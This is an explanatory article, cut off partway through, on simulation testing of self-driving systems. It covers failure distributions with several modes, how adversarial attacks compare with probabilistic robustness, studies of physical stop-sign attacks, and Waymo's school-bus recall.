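# Testing the robustness of autonomous driving systems beyond known attacks: generating scenarios that cover many modes of failure

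## How is a self-driving system tested in simulation, and what is a failure mode?

An automated driving system is the software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver. Developers test such systems on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, where a computer program models the road and everyone on it. Simulation matters most for dangerous situations such as collisions, which are rare in ordinary traffic and unsafe to stage with real cyclists. *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that a car would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to gather data on collisions. The hard part is deciding which situations to simulate. One line of research tries to generate situations that expose all the separate ways a system can fail, whereas many searches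 stop after finding one.

Regulators now use evidence from simulation too. On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate their designs through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). However, a million simulated crossings without a collision are weak evidence of safety if every crossing was easy.

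### One crossing, from start to finish

In an example scenario, a car drives north through an intersection while a cyclist approaches on the cross street. The car is the ego vehicle, and the software that drives it is the system under test. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages that this software usually has. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light), perception turns the data into objects with positions, planning chooses a path, and control issues the steering and braking commands. A test can cover all of these stages or only some of them. Ding and colleagues gave the six driving agents they compared the cyclist's position and velocity directly as numbers, so their tests could not show whether a car would overlook a cyclist at dusk.

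A scenario is the set of numbers that fixes one run. Ding and colleagues built a crossing much like this one in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and described each scenario by four numbers, the cyclist's starting position and starting velocity:

$$\mathbf{x} = [p_x,\; p_y,\; v_x,\; v_y]$$

If the origin is the centre of the intersection, $\mathbf{x} = [-20,\, 3,\, 5,\, 0]$ puts the cyclist 20 metres west and 3 metres north of it, riding east at 5 metres a second. She keeps that velocity until the run ends.

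*A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues) divides a driving scenario into the static surroundings (road shape, signs, traffic lights), the initial conditions of everything that moves, and how those things behave over time. The four numbers in the cyclist test vary only the initial conditions, so searching over them cannot find a failure that requires a second cyclist or a cyclist who swerves.

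A tester can also disturb the ego vehicle's measurements of the traffic instead of the traffic itself. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) start every run of their intersection test from the same traffic situation and vary the error in the other car's measured position and velocity. The error is four numbers at each of 24 time steps, so a scenario is a list of 96 numbers.

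Once the tester has chosen $\mathbf{x}$, the simulator places the cyclist. It then repeatedly passes observations to the system under test, receives a driving command and moves everything forward by a fraction of a second. This produces a trajectory $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$, which records where everything was at each step. The function $f$ combines the driving software and the simulated world. This is called black-box testing because the tester does not need to know what is inside $f$. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, which includes a large neural network even when its developer has all the weights. Black-box testing seldom proves safety. If a search finds no failure, confidence in the system grows with the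 number of samples, but there may still be failures in scenarios that were not sampled.

### When a run counts as a failure

From each trajectory the tester computes a safety margin $\rho$, a number that falls as the run gets closer to failure. For the crossing, the obvious choice is the smallest distance between car and cyclist at any moment. (Several papers call $\rho$ "robustness", an unlucky name, since the robustness of the whole system is what the tests are supposed to measure.) The run is a failure when the margin reaches a threshold:

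$$\rho(f(\mathbf{x})) \le r_{\text{fail}}$$

The simulation test gives a number rather than only a pass or fail, because a car that misses a cyclist by 5 metres and one that misses her by 30 centimetres would both pass. The margin distinguishes the two, and a search algorithm can use it to move towards collisions by looking for scenarios where the margin is smaller.

Different testers choose different thresholds. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) count only collisions, where the separation is zero. Delecki and colleagues use the same family of simulated intersections but count any separation below 0.06 in the simulator's length units. Some of their failures would be close passes by the first study's definition, so the two studies' failure rates can't be compared directly.

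What the margin measures matters at least as much. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) describes two incidents with Waymo robotaxis that the US National Transportation Safety Board was investigating in March 2026. In Santa Monica, a student got out of a queued car and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. In Austin, a robotaxi stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms without a crash. A margin that measures only distance to the nearest person could well have scored the Austin run as safe.

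### The base distribution and the failure distribution

The base distribution $p(\mathbf{x})$ describes how likely each scenario is in ordinary operation by giving it a probability density. According to Corso and colleagues, this distribution can come from expert knowledge or from data. For the cyclist, Ding and colleagues fitted a model to inD, a set of road-user trajectories that a drone recorded at German intersections. The model gives a high density to a cyclist on a usual path and a low density to one riding against the recorded traffic. For sensor errors, Delecki, Wang and their colleagues assume a bell curve centred on zero in their two studies, so small errors are more likely than large ones.

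The failure distribution keeps the failures and throws everything else away:

$$p^{*}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbb{1}\left[\rho(f(\mathbf{x})) \le r_{\text{fail}}\right]\, p(\mathbf{x})}{P_{\text{fail}}}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so every safe scenario gets probability zero. Failures keep the same relative probabilities as in the base distribution, so a collision scenario that is ten times as common as another in traffic is also ten times as common here. Dividing by $P_{\text{fail}}$, the overall probability of failure, makes the total probability equal one. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) gives a definition of this form for a black-box driving system.

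The formula assumes that $\mathbf{x}$ fully determines how a run turns out, which is not always true. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the other car behaves partly at random, so the same list of sensor errors can lead to a collision in one run and not in another. Their version of the formula replaces the 0 or 1 with the probability that the run fails.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 8 in every 100,000 crossings end in a collision, 6 with a fast cyclist from the west and 2 with a slow cyclist from the east. Under the base distribution, these collisions have a combined probability of only 0.008%. Under the failure distribution, collisions with the fast cyclist have a probability of 75% and those with the slow cyclist 25%.

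### What a mode is

The two collisions can have unrelated causes. In the first, the planner might use too low a speed for cyclists, predict that the car will clear the crossing in time, and brake too late. In the second, the car might set off when the cyclist is already close and clip her as she leaves the far lane. Making the car brake earlier for fast traffic would fix the first failure but not the second. Failures of these two kinds form separate regions in the space of scenarios, with safe crossings between them. Each region is a mode of the failure distribution, and a distribution with several modes is multimodal.

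Delecki and colleagues use a toy problem with two numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. A failure occurs when the first number is either at least 3 or at most -3, and the second is at least 3. The failures therefore fill two corners of the plane, one around $(3, 3)$ and one around $(-3, 3)$. The point halfway between these, $(0, 3)$, is safe. Making small changes to a failure in one corner can lead to the other corner only by crossing a wide safe region. In their second example, a controller balances a pendulum upright, and the pendulum can fall to the left or to the right.

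The word "mode" has two meanings here. In statistics it is a peak of a distribution, while in engineering a failure mode is a way of failing. In the pendulum example, the distribution has two peaks, but an engineer might well treat a fall to the left and a fall to the right as one fault. The two meanings usually match closely enough, because different causes tend to need different scenarios. When they don't, the number of peaks is only a rough count of faults.

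Some kinds of failure can also be far more common than others. Wang and colleagues ran simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks to measure how often a car with noisy sensors (the ego vehicle) collides with another car at a four-way intersection. The ego vehicle always arrives from the south. They set the sensor noise high enough to produce enough collisions to measure, so the rates don't estimate how often real cars collide, but they differ greatly depending on which direction the other car comes from. The last column of the table assumes that the other car comes equally often from each side.

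| Other car arrives from | Simulated runs | Collisions | Collision rate | Share of all collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2,500,000 | 1,892 | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.8% |
| East | 11,000,000 | 1,017 | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.6% |
| West | 50,000,000 | 1,083 | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5% |
| South | 707,200,000 | 1,028 | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2% |

Each row covers one direction, which may include several failure modes. Still, a tester who drew a hundred of these collisions at random would most likely see none with a car from the south, even though the simulations contain more than a thousand such collisions.

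"Multimodal" here always has the statistical sense of having several peaks. In the literature on self-driving cars, the word can also describe a system that combines several kinds of sensor. Tang and colleagues explain that perception software often fuses camera, radar and LiDAR data to detect objects, which many engineers would call multimodal perception. A car's failure distribution can have one peak or several, however many sensors the car has.

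### Three tasks for a tester

Corso and colleagues sort black-box safety validation into three tasks. The simplest is falsification, the search for any scenario at all that makes the system fail:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } \rho(f(\mathbf{x})) \le r_{\text{fail}}$$

It settles whether the system can fail. One collision is enough, however far-fetched, and the base distribution plays no part.

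Most-likely failure analysis brings the base distribution in. Of all the failures, the tester wants the one with the highest density:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad \rho(f(\mathbf{x})) \le r_{\text{fail}}$$

This identifies the single failure that is most plausible in ordinary operation, which may not belong to the most common kind of failure. In the invented example, the fast cyclist from the west accounts for three quarters of the collisions. But if those collisions are spread over many speeds and starting points, while the slow cyclist's are packed into a narrow band, the probability density may be highest at one of the slow cyclist's collisions.

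The third task is to estimate the probability of failure, which is the average of the 0-or-1 indicator when scenarios follow the base distribution:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p}\left[\mathbb{1}\left[\rho(f(\mathbf{x})) \le r_{\text{fail}}\right]\right]$$

Failure probability estimation measures how often the system fails, the figure that matters for acceptance and certification. Because failures are rare, testers usually use importance sampling, which means drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and correcting the estimate afterwards. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that this work also serves the other two tasks, falsification (finding any failure) and finding the most likely failure, because the estimate requires a collection of failures.

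Falsification, most-likely failure analysis and estimating the probability of failure don't require the tester to find every failure mode. The first two need only one scenario. An estimate of the probability of failure can omit a rare mode and still be nearly correct. In the table above, a method that overlooked every collision with a car from the south would underestimate the total by about 0.2%, too little to notice. Researchers are therefore also interested in drawing samples from the whole failure distribution. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) treats this as a key step of safety validation and contrasts it with falsification, which aims at a single failure example or failure mode.

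### The argument of 2020

Ding and colleagues argue for covering many modes of failure instead of relying on known attacks, which are published procedures that search for an input, usually a slightly altered one, on which a neural network errs. They make three claims. First, attacks address only extreme conditions, so they do not evaluate a system comprehensively, and tests at several levels of stress would reveal more. Second, some of the inputs that attacks find rarely occur in the world, because limiting the size of an alteration does not make the altered input likely, and requiring a robot to handle such inputs wastes resources. Third, dangerous scenarios usually form several modes, but most attacks and evaluation methods concentrate on one, so a system that has learned to handle one kind of danger may still fail at the rest. Their introduction supports this third claim with a drawing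 of cyclists' starting points and a citation to work on robotic grasping, so it is a reasonable assumption about traffic but not yet a finding. They propose a flow-based generator, a neural network that learns to produce dangerous scenarios from all the modes. The three claims need separate evidence because any of them could hold without the others. For example, a method could find a frequent failure yet miss many other kinds, or cover many kinds of collision that never happen on real roads.

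## What does testing against known attacks establish, and what does it leave out?

Ding and colleagues' first objection to known attacks is that these attacks cover only extreme conditions. Worst-case testing is meant to examine extreme conditions, so whether this is a weakness depends on what an attack computes and what the tester wants to know.

The tester first fixes a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes. For an image, this is usually every change that moves no pixel's brightness by more than a small amount, such as 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. For the cyclist crossing, it could be every shift of her starting point by up to a metre. The tester also needs a loss $\ell$, a number that rises as the outcome gets worse. In the crossing, the safety margin with its sign reversed would do. Worst-case evaluation looks for the largest loss that any allowed change can cause:

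$$L_{\max}(\mathbf{x}) = \max_{\boldsymbol{\delta} \in \Delta}\; \ell(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta})$$

If $L_{\max}$ stays below the level that counts as a failure, $\ell_{\text{fail}}$, then no allowed change makes the system fail.

### Passing an attack proves little

Nobody can try every change. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so an attack climbs towards a high loss instead. Projected gradient descent (PGD), one of the standard attacks, computes for each number whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It nudges all the numbers accordingly, moves any that have left $\Delta$ back to its edge, and repeats. The output is a single change $\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$, and because this is itself an allowed change, its loss can't exceed the maximum:

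$$\ell(\mathbf{x} + \hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}) \;\le\; L_{\max}(\mathbf{x})$$

If the left side reaches $\ell_{\text{fail}}$, the right side does too, and the tester has found a failing input. Otherwise, the true maximum could still be anywhere above the left side. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) describes gradient-based attacks as lower bounds on the maximum. The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, and a gradient-based attack can stop at one well below the highest.

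Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, attacked a network that classifies photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small images in ten classes. The network classified 3.10% of the photographs correctly under three steps of PGD, 0.05% under ten steps, and 0.00% under AutoAttack, a suite of stronger attacks. A tester who stopped after three steps would have overestimated the network's robustness.

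### Neither result is a failure rate

Suppose controllers A and B both drive the crossing, and the same attack, which slightly shifts the cyclist's starting point and speed, makes both hit her. In ordinary traffic, A fails in 1 of every 10,000 scenarios and B in 1 of every 10 million. Over a million crossings, A would cause about 100 collisions, while B would most likely cause none (the expected number is 0.1). The attack doesn't show this difference, and repeating it from a thousand starting scenarios wouldn't either, if it can reach a failing scenario for each controller from every start.

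Ranking systems by the severity of their worst case can even favour the one more likely to crash. If the attack makes B collide at 40 kilometres an hour and A at 20, this ranking puts B below A, although B is a thousand times less likely than A to hit anyone.

A simple attack can make a system fail even when it otherwise fails very rarely, in large part because there are so many inputs. In the sensor-error tests of Delecki and colleagues, a scenario is a list of 96 errors. If a collision happened only when each error had a particular sign, positive for some and negative for others, an attack could set all the signs in a single step. Independent errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative would produce that pattern about once in $2^{96}$ runs, or once in 80 billion billion billion.

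*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* reports measurements that parallel the two controllers, though with a much smaller gap. Wang and colleagues tested four image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of all four to 0.01% or less. But under random noise drawn from a bell curve, ResNet18 kept 95.28% of its correct answers and VGG16 kept 89.08%. VGG16 therefore makes more than twice as many errors under noise, a difference the attack results don't show.

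The system with the better attack score can also be the wrong choice. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang and colleagues imagine a network that diagnoses disease from scans. It withstands every allowed change on 80% of scans, but random scanner noise often causes it to misclassify the other 20%. A second network withstands 95% of random changes overall, but withstands every allowed change on far fewer scans. The first network has the better worst-case score, yet it would misdiagnose many patients. However, the paper explicitly presents its noise-based measure as a complement to worst-case testing, not a replacement.

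### Attackers and proofs

A failure that rarely happens by chance can still be caused deliberately. Someone who can tamper with a car's position measurements can choose the rare combination of errors that makes it crash, and controller B then crashes as readily as controller A. Since every car in a fleet may run the same software, an input that crashes one will probably crash the rest.

An attacker in effect replaces the base distribution with one that puts all its probability on a single bad input. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* includes a proof that, if the noise may follow any distribution, the lowest possible probability of a correct answer equals the worst-case score. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) expect malicious actors to have little use for their method of estimating failure rates, because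 ordinary optimization already finds exploits and such actors don't care how often a failure occurs by chance.

Worst-case testing has a second strength, which has nothing to do with attackers. Formal verification works from the other side of the inequality and proves that $L_{\max}$ lies below $\ell_{\text{fail}}$. Suppose that such a proof holds for every starting scenario. Failures can then come only from disturbances outside the set:

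$$P_{\text{fail}} \;\le\; \Pr\left[\boldsymbol{\delta} \notin \Delta\right]$$

If the set $\Delta$ contains every disturbance that occurs in ordinary operation, the failure rate is zero. If it contains all but one in a billion of them, the failure rate is at most one in a billion, and the tester doesn't need to know how the disturbances are distributed within $\Delta$. Random testing can't give this much certainty, however many tests are run.

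It is difficult to prove anything over a set that large. Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with MountainCar, a toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Other researchers had proved that a neural network controller would score above 90 from every starting position in a certain range, provided that the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting velocity and ran 50 million simulations, the controller missed the required score in about 1.6 of every 100,000 runs. The proof was correct, but it covered only cars that started at rest. Verification also requires a model in a formal language and access to the system's internals, and testers seldom have either for a complete driving system.

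Small sets are a problem for image recognition too. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) gives the example of a camera that shakes on a bumpy road and produces rotated or blurred pictures. Rotating a picture by a few degrees can change many pixels by far more than 8 brightness steps, so even a proof over the usual set would not cover that rotation.

The 2020 objection therefore holds for attacks that come without a proof, including attacks on complete driving systems. It also holds for proofs over sets that leave out much of what happens on the road. It does not hold for a proof over a wide enough set, and it is irrelevant when the danger is sabotage.

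### Asking that most changes be harmless

Probabilistic robustness is a compromise between the worst case and the average. The tester chooses a probability distribution $r$ over the allowed changes and a tolerance $\tau$, and requires that

$$\Pr_{\boldsymbol{\delta} \sim r}\left[\,\ell(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) \ge \ell_{\text{fail}}\,\right] \;\le\; \tau$$

With $\tau = 0.01$, the system passes if at least 99% of random changes are harmless. With $\tau = 0$, failing changes may exist only if their total probability is zero, which is nearly the worst-case requirement. Zhang and colleagues justify the tolerance by citing ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards, which accepts that some risk remains after all measures to reduce it.

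A tester can check the condition by sampling, without access to the network's internals. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of samples $n$ that keeps the measured rate within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1 - \alpha$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, estimating a rate to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 samples, and estimating it to within 1 in 10,000 takes about 184 million. *PRoA* uses an adaptive version of the inequality, which lets the tester keep sampling until the answer is clear, but very small rates still require many samples.

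Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a training method in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They replace the maximum loss with the loss level that at most a fraction $\tau$ of the random changes exceed. Because that level is hard to minimize directly, the training minimizes the average loss over the worst fraction $\tau$ of changes, which is always at least as high as that level. They suspect that worst-case training loses accuracy mostly because of a few rare inputs. For a simplified problem with two bell-shaped classes, they prove that the accuracy lost by guarding against all but a fraction $\tau$ of changes shrinks towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows. The accuracy lost by guarding against every change does not shrink.

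The CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice of test matters. Each pixel could change by up to 8 brightness steps, and the random changes were drawn uniformly from that range. The adversarial training method in the table is DALE, which did best under attack among the five variants tested.

| Training method | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under PGD attack | Images robust to 99% of random changes |
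|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The probabilistically robust network is the best of the three under random noise, so it is preferable where only noise is expected. The paper claims a lead of more than six percentage points over every rival at this tolerance, but its table gives 5.65. Under attack, the same network is the worst of the three and offers almost no protection. On MNIST, a simpler collection of handwritten digits, the gap under random noise was much smaller. The new method scored 98.54% on the random test, against 98.34% for a network with PGD-based adversarial training, which also resisted the attack on 94.45% of images.

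### When nobody knows the noise

A uniform distribution over pixel changes is convenient, but no camera produces it. In work that first appeared in November 2025, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang and colleagues try to do without a fixed distribution. They define robustness as the lowest probability of a correct answer over a whole family $\mathcal{P}$ of noise distributions:

$$\inf_{\omega \in \mathcal{P}}\; \Pr_{\boldsymbol{\delta} \sim \omega}\left[\,\text{the answer is correct}\,\right]$$

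In practice, $\omega$ is a mixture of several bell curves, and a small neural network learns where to place them so that the classifier makes as many errors as possible. The resulting score must lie between the worst-case score and the score under any one distribution in the family. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 scored 76.29% under this learned noise and 95.28% under ordinary bell-curve noise. ResNet50, a larger network, scored 86.84% and 92.42%. ResNet18 is therefore more robust than ResNet50 under ordinary noise but less robust under the learned noise. Ranking two systems by failure rate can put them in the wrong order if there is no credible base distribution.

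The new score is less cautious than its definition suggests, because it too comes from a search that may stop before finding the worst noise distribution. Letting the noise depend on the image can only lower the true minimum. Yet with seven bell curves, the measured score for ResNet18 rose from 73.25% when all images shared the same noise distribution to 84.17% when the noise depended on the image. The second search therefore missed worse distributions, and its score is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

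*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, returns to training. Standard adversarial training chooses the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average worst-case loss, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[L_{\max}(\mathbf{x})]$. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, instead draw altered images at random, favouring those that are both close to the original and hard to classify, and then give less weight to the most extreme ones. They motivate this with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. After some algebra, their bound reduces to

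$$\Pr\left[\,\text{the answer is correct}\,\right] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\delta} \sim r}\left[\ell(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta})\right]}{\ell_*}$$

where $\ell_*$ is the smallest loss at which the classifier errs. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $\ell_*$ is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because a network that errs has given the correct class at most half of the probability. An average loss of 0.07 under random noise therefore guarantees about 90% correct answers. The practical algorithm drops a factor that it can't compute, so the case for it rests on experiments more than on the bound.

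In those experiments, the method scored highest under random noise in all sixteen comparisons, which covered two image collections, two networks and four noise levels. Its lead over the next best method ranged from 0.12 to 3.54 percentage points. The results table doesn't show how much scores varied between training runs, so the smallest leads may be due to chance. The gain over plain PGD training was sometimes larger. On CIFAR-100, for example, the larger network's score at the highest noise level rose from 58.99% to 67.12%, but its accuracy under the PGD attack fell from 24.04% to 17.26%.

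Even with a well-chosen tolerance, a car can pass with a whole mode of failure undetected, because the total collision rate doesn't show how many kinds of failure contribute to it. In the invented example of the fast and the slow cyclist, the two faults together cause 8 collisions in every 100,000 crossings, so a car with a tolerance of 10 in 100,000 would pass with both unrepaired.

### How often, and in which ways

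Sinha and colleagues argue that, for autonomous systems in general, the overall frequency of failure and the relative likelihood of its modes matter more than whether failures exist. In an open environment such as a city, it is trivial to show that a car can fail, because a moving car will hit a pedestrian placed one metre in front of it. Ding and colleagues cite similar claims that neural networks always have some loophole for an attacker. If every serious candidate can fail, learning that a particular one can fail does not help in choosing between them.

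They tested this with neural bridge sampling, a method that moves simulated scenarios gradually from ordinary conditions towards failure. One test compared two neural network agents that drive a simulated racing car on randomly generated tracks. Their average scores were almost equal, 903 and 899, each with a standard deviation of nearly 50. But the first agent scored 150 or less on about 25 tracks in a million, and the second on about 9.5. These reference rates come from 2 million ordinary simulations, which would contain only about 50 and 19 such failures, so the ratio between the two rates is rough.

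The agents also failed in different ways, the first in two distinct modes and the second in one. Sinha and colleagues identified these modes by projecting the 24 numbers that describe a track onto two dimensions, and used a looser definition of failure, a score of 225 or less, so the count is tentative.

A test of two designs for a landing rocket shows why failure modes need separate attention. In simulated wind, the second design missed a landing pad of 15 metres' radius in 24 of every 100,000 landings, compared with 2.3 for the first, but its failures were more concentrated. An engineer who needed the safer rocket today would choose the first design, but one with time for a single repair might do better with the second if one kind of gust causes most of its misses.

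Frequency estimates are only as good as the base distribution behind them, a weakness that worst-case results don't have. Sinha and colleagues assume that this distribution is known, and they warn that a gap between the simulated and real distributions could make people overconfident in the system.

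## Do known attacks resemble the failures that occur on the road?

A pattern stuck to a stop sign endangers people only if it makes a car drive through the junction without stopping. The software that links the sign-detecting neural network to the brakes can make up for missed detections, so an attack can succeed against the network without changing what the car does. This matters for Ding and colleagues' second claim from 2020, that some of the inputs attacks find rarely occur in the world. Tests on whole vehicles show how much danger attacks cause, and recall and investigation files describe failures that happened without an attack.

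### From a missed sign to a missed stop

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three published attacks meant to make a detector miss the sign. They filmed the signs beside a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They ran the video through four common object detectors and recorded how often each detected the sign in each of nine stretches of road. Finally, a simulated car with complete tracking, planning and control software drove towards a simulated sign and detected it at the measured rates.

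The five pairings of attack and detector hid the sign at average rates between 5.2% and 71.2%, but none made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour in ten runs per setting.

The tracker, the software that follows an object from one video frame to the next, explains much of this. With the settings of Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, a tracker starts following an object after four consecutive detections and drops it only after six consecutive misses. Under one of the attacks, the detector still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. If misses are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in six given consecutive frames is $0.096^6$, or less than one in a million.

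Braking distance explains the rest. At 30 miles per hour, the simulated car needs about 15 metres to stop. Missing the sign at 40 metres does no harm, because the car can still detect it later and brake in time. Missing it at 5 metres hardly matters, because by then the car is either already braking or too close to stop. An attack has to hide the sign between those distances, where the published attacks hid it only about a third of the time.

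The altered sign's average miss rate of 71.2% over all nine stretches is also only slightly higher than the unaltered sign's 66.4%. The detector, YOLO v2, could not detect either sign beyond 20 metres.

Ten clean runs are weak evidence, though, because a car that ran the sign 26% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing them. The simulation also dropped detections independently from frame to frame, whereas low sun can hide a real sign for many frames in a row. Six consecutive misses are probably more common on the road than in the simulation.

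The same paper also contains the strongest evidence against the reassuring result. Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned two of the attacks to account for the whole vehicle, and the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average.

| Detector | Speed | Sign missed, published attack | Sign missed, redesigned attack | Line crossed, published attack | Line crossed, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
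| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 100% |

A further adjustment raised the one remaining zero to 10%. The miss rate is a poor predictor of what the car will do. At 25 miles per hour, the car never crossed the line with YOLO v2, which had a miss rate of 71.2%, but it crossed in four runs out of ten with YOLO v3, which had a miss rate of 70.4%.

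The comparison includes only settings in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. That rule excludes YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 miles per hour and YOLO v3 at 35. YOLO v2 fails at 35 because the car needs about 20 metres to stop and the detector finds nothing beyond 20 metres, so a test with an ordinary sign is enough to expose the failure.

Even the published attacks sometimes worked under other conditions. A car that brakes gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, needs about 36 metres to stop from 35 miles per hour. With gentle braking, one published attack made the car run the stop sign in 20% of runs under one tracker setting and 50% under another. Over six combinations of tracker and brake settings, it averaged 18%, against about 98% for the redesigned version. In simulations of an older attack that hides pedestrians, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, and in about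 82% after the redesign. So the finding of no violations with stop signs and hard braking doesn't extend to attacks in general.

### Cars on sale and a small research car

Commercial cars were harder to attack than research software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from best-selling US brands, all from 2023 or 2024. They drove the cars at 5 miles per hour past stop signs and speed-limit signs in an empty rooftop car park. Every car recognized the unaltered signs each time. The researchers tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, three times each. The attack never worked in 28 of them and worked every time in the other two, which both targeted the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against other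 networks.

One likely reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory after it is out of view. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four models kept the sign in memory until they had passed that spot. An ordinary tracker usually keeps an object for less than three seconds.

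This memory makes a sign harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose the car has $k$ separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $q$, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, while a fake sign has to fool the car only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = q^k \qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $k = 5$, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. When the researchers accounted for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% by the older measures to 6.6% or less. But a car with this memory would also keep an ordinary mistake, such as a speed limit read from a sign on a side road.

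Memory can't fully explain the low success rate. The only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car that the attacks fooled had memory. Manufacturers keep their networks secret, so the researchers had to prepare their attacks on publicly available ones, and the patterns may not have worked on the cars' networks. The tests recorded only whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, so they don't show whether a car would have braked.

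Attacks can also disturb the steering of a small physical vehicle. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran ten trials of each attack on a research car that follows a marked track at 1 to 2 metres a second. A network steers the car using images from one camera. In runs without an attack, the steering value deviated by 0.018 on average. Two standard attacks on the camera image raised this to 0.27 and 0.42, and false lane lines from a projector raised it to 0.27.

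Random noise in the image produced a deviation of 0.20, nearly three quarters of that produced by the weaker of the two standard attacks. By the stated settings, those attacks could change a pixel by about 57 of 255 brightness steps, far more than the usual 8 in tests of image classifiers. Unlike the projector, they also required prior access to the car's software. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure collisions or lane departures, and they caution that the results may not transfer to larger vehicles with several kinds of sensor.

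### A bus that the car had recognized

Some of the best-documented failures in ordinary traffic involve Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. US drivers must wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Two parts of the software combined to cause this, according to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One part kept the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and had been in use for some time without producing this behaviour. The other, a new method of predicting what other road users would do, arrived with a software release on August 20, 2025. With the new predictions, the software sometimes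 determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the path.

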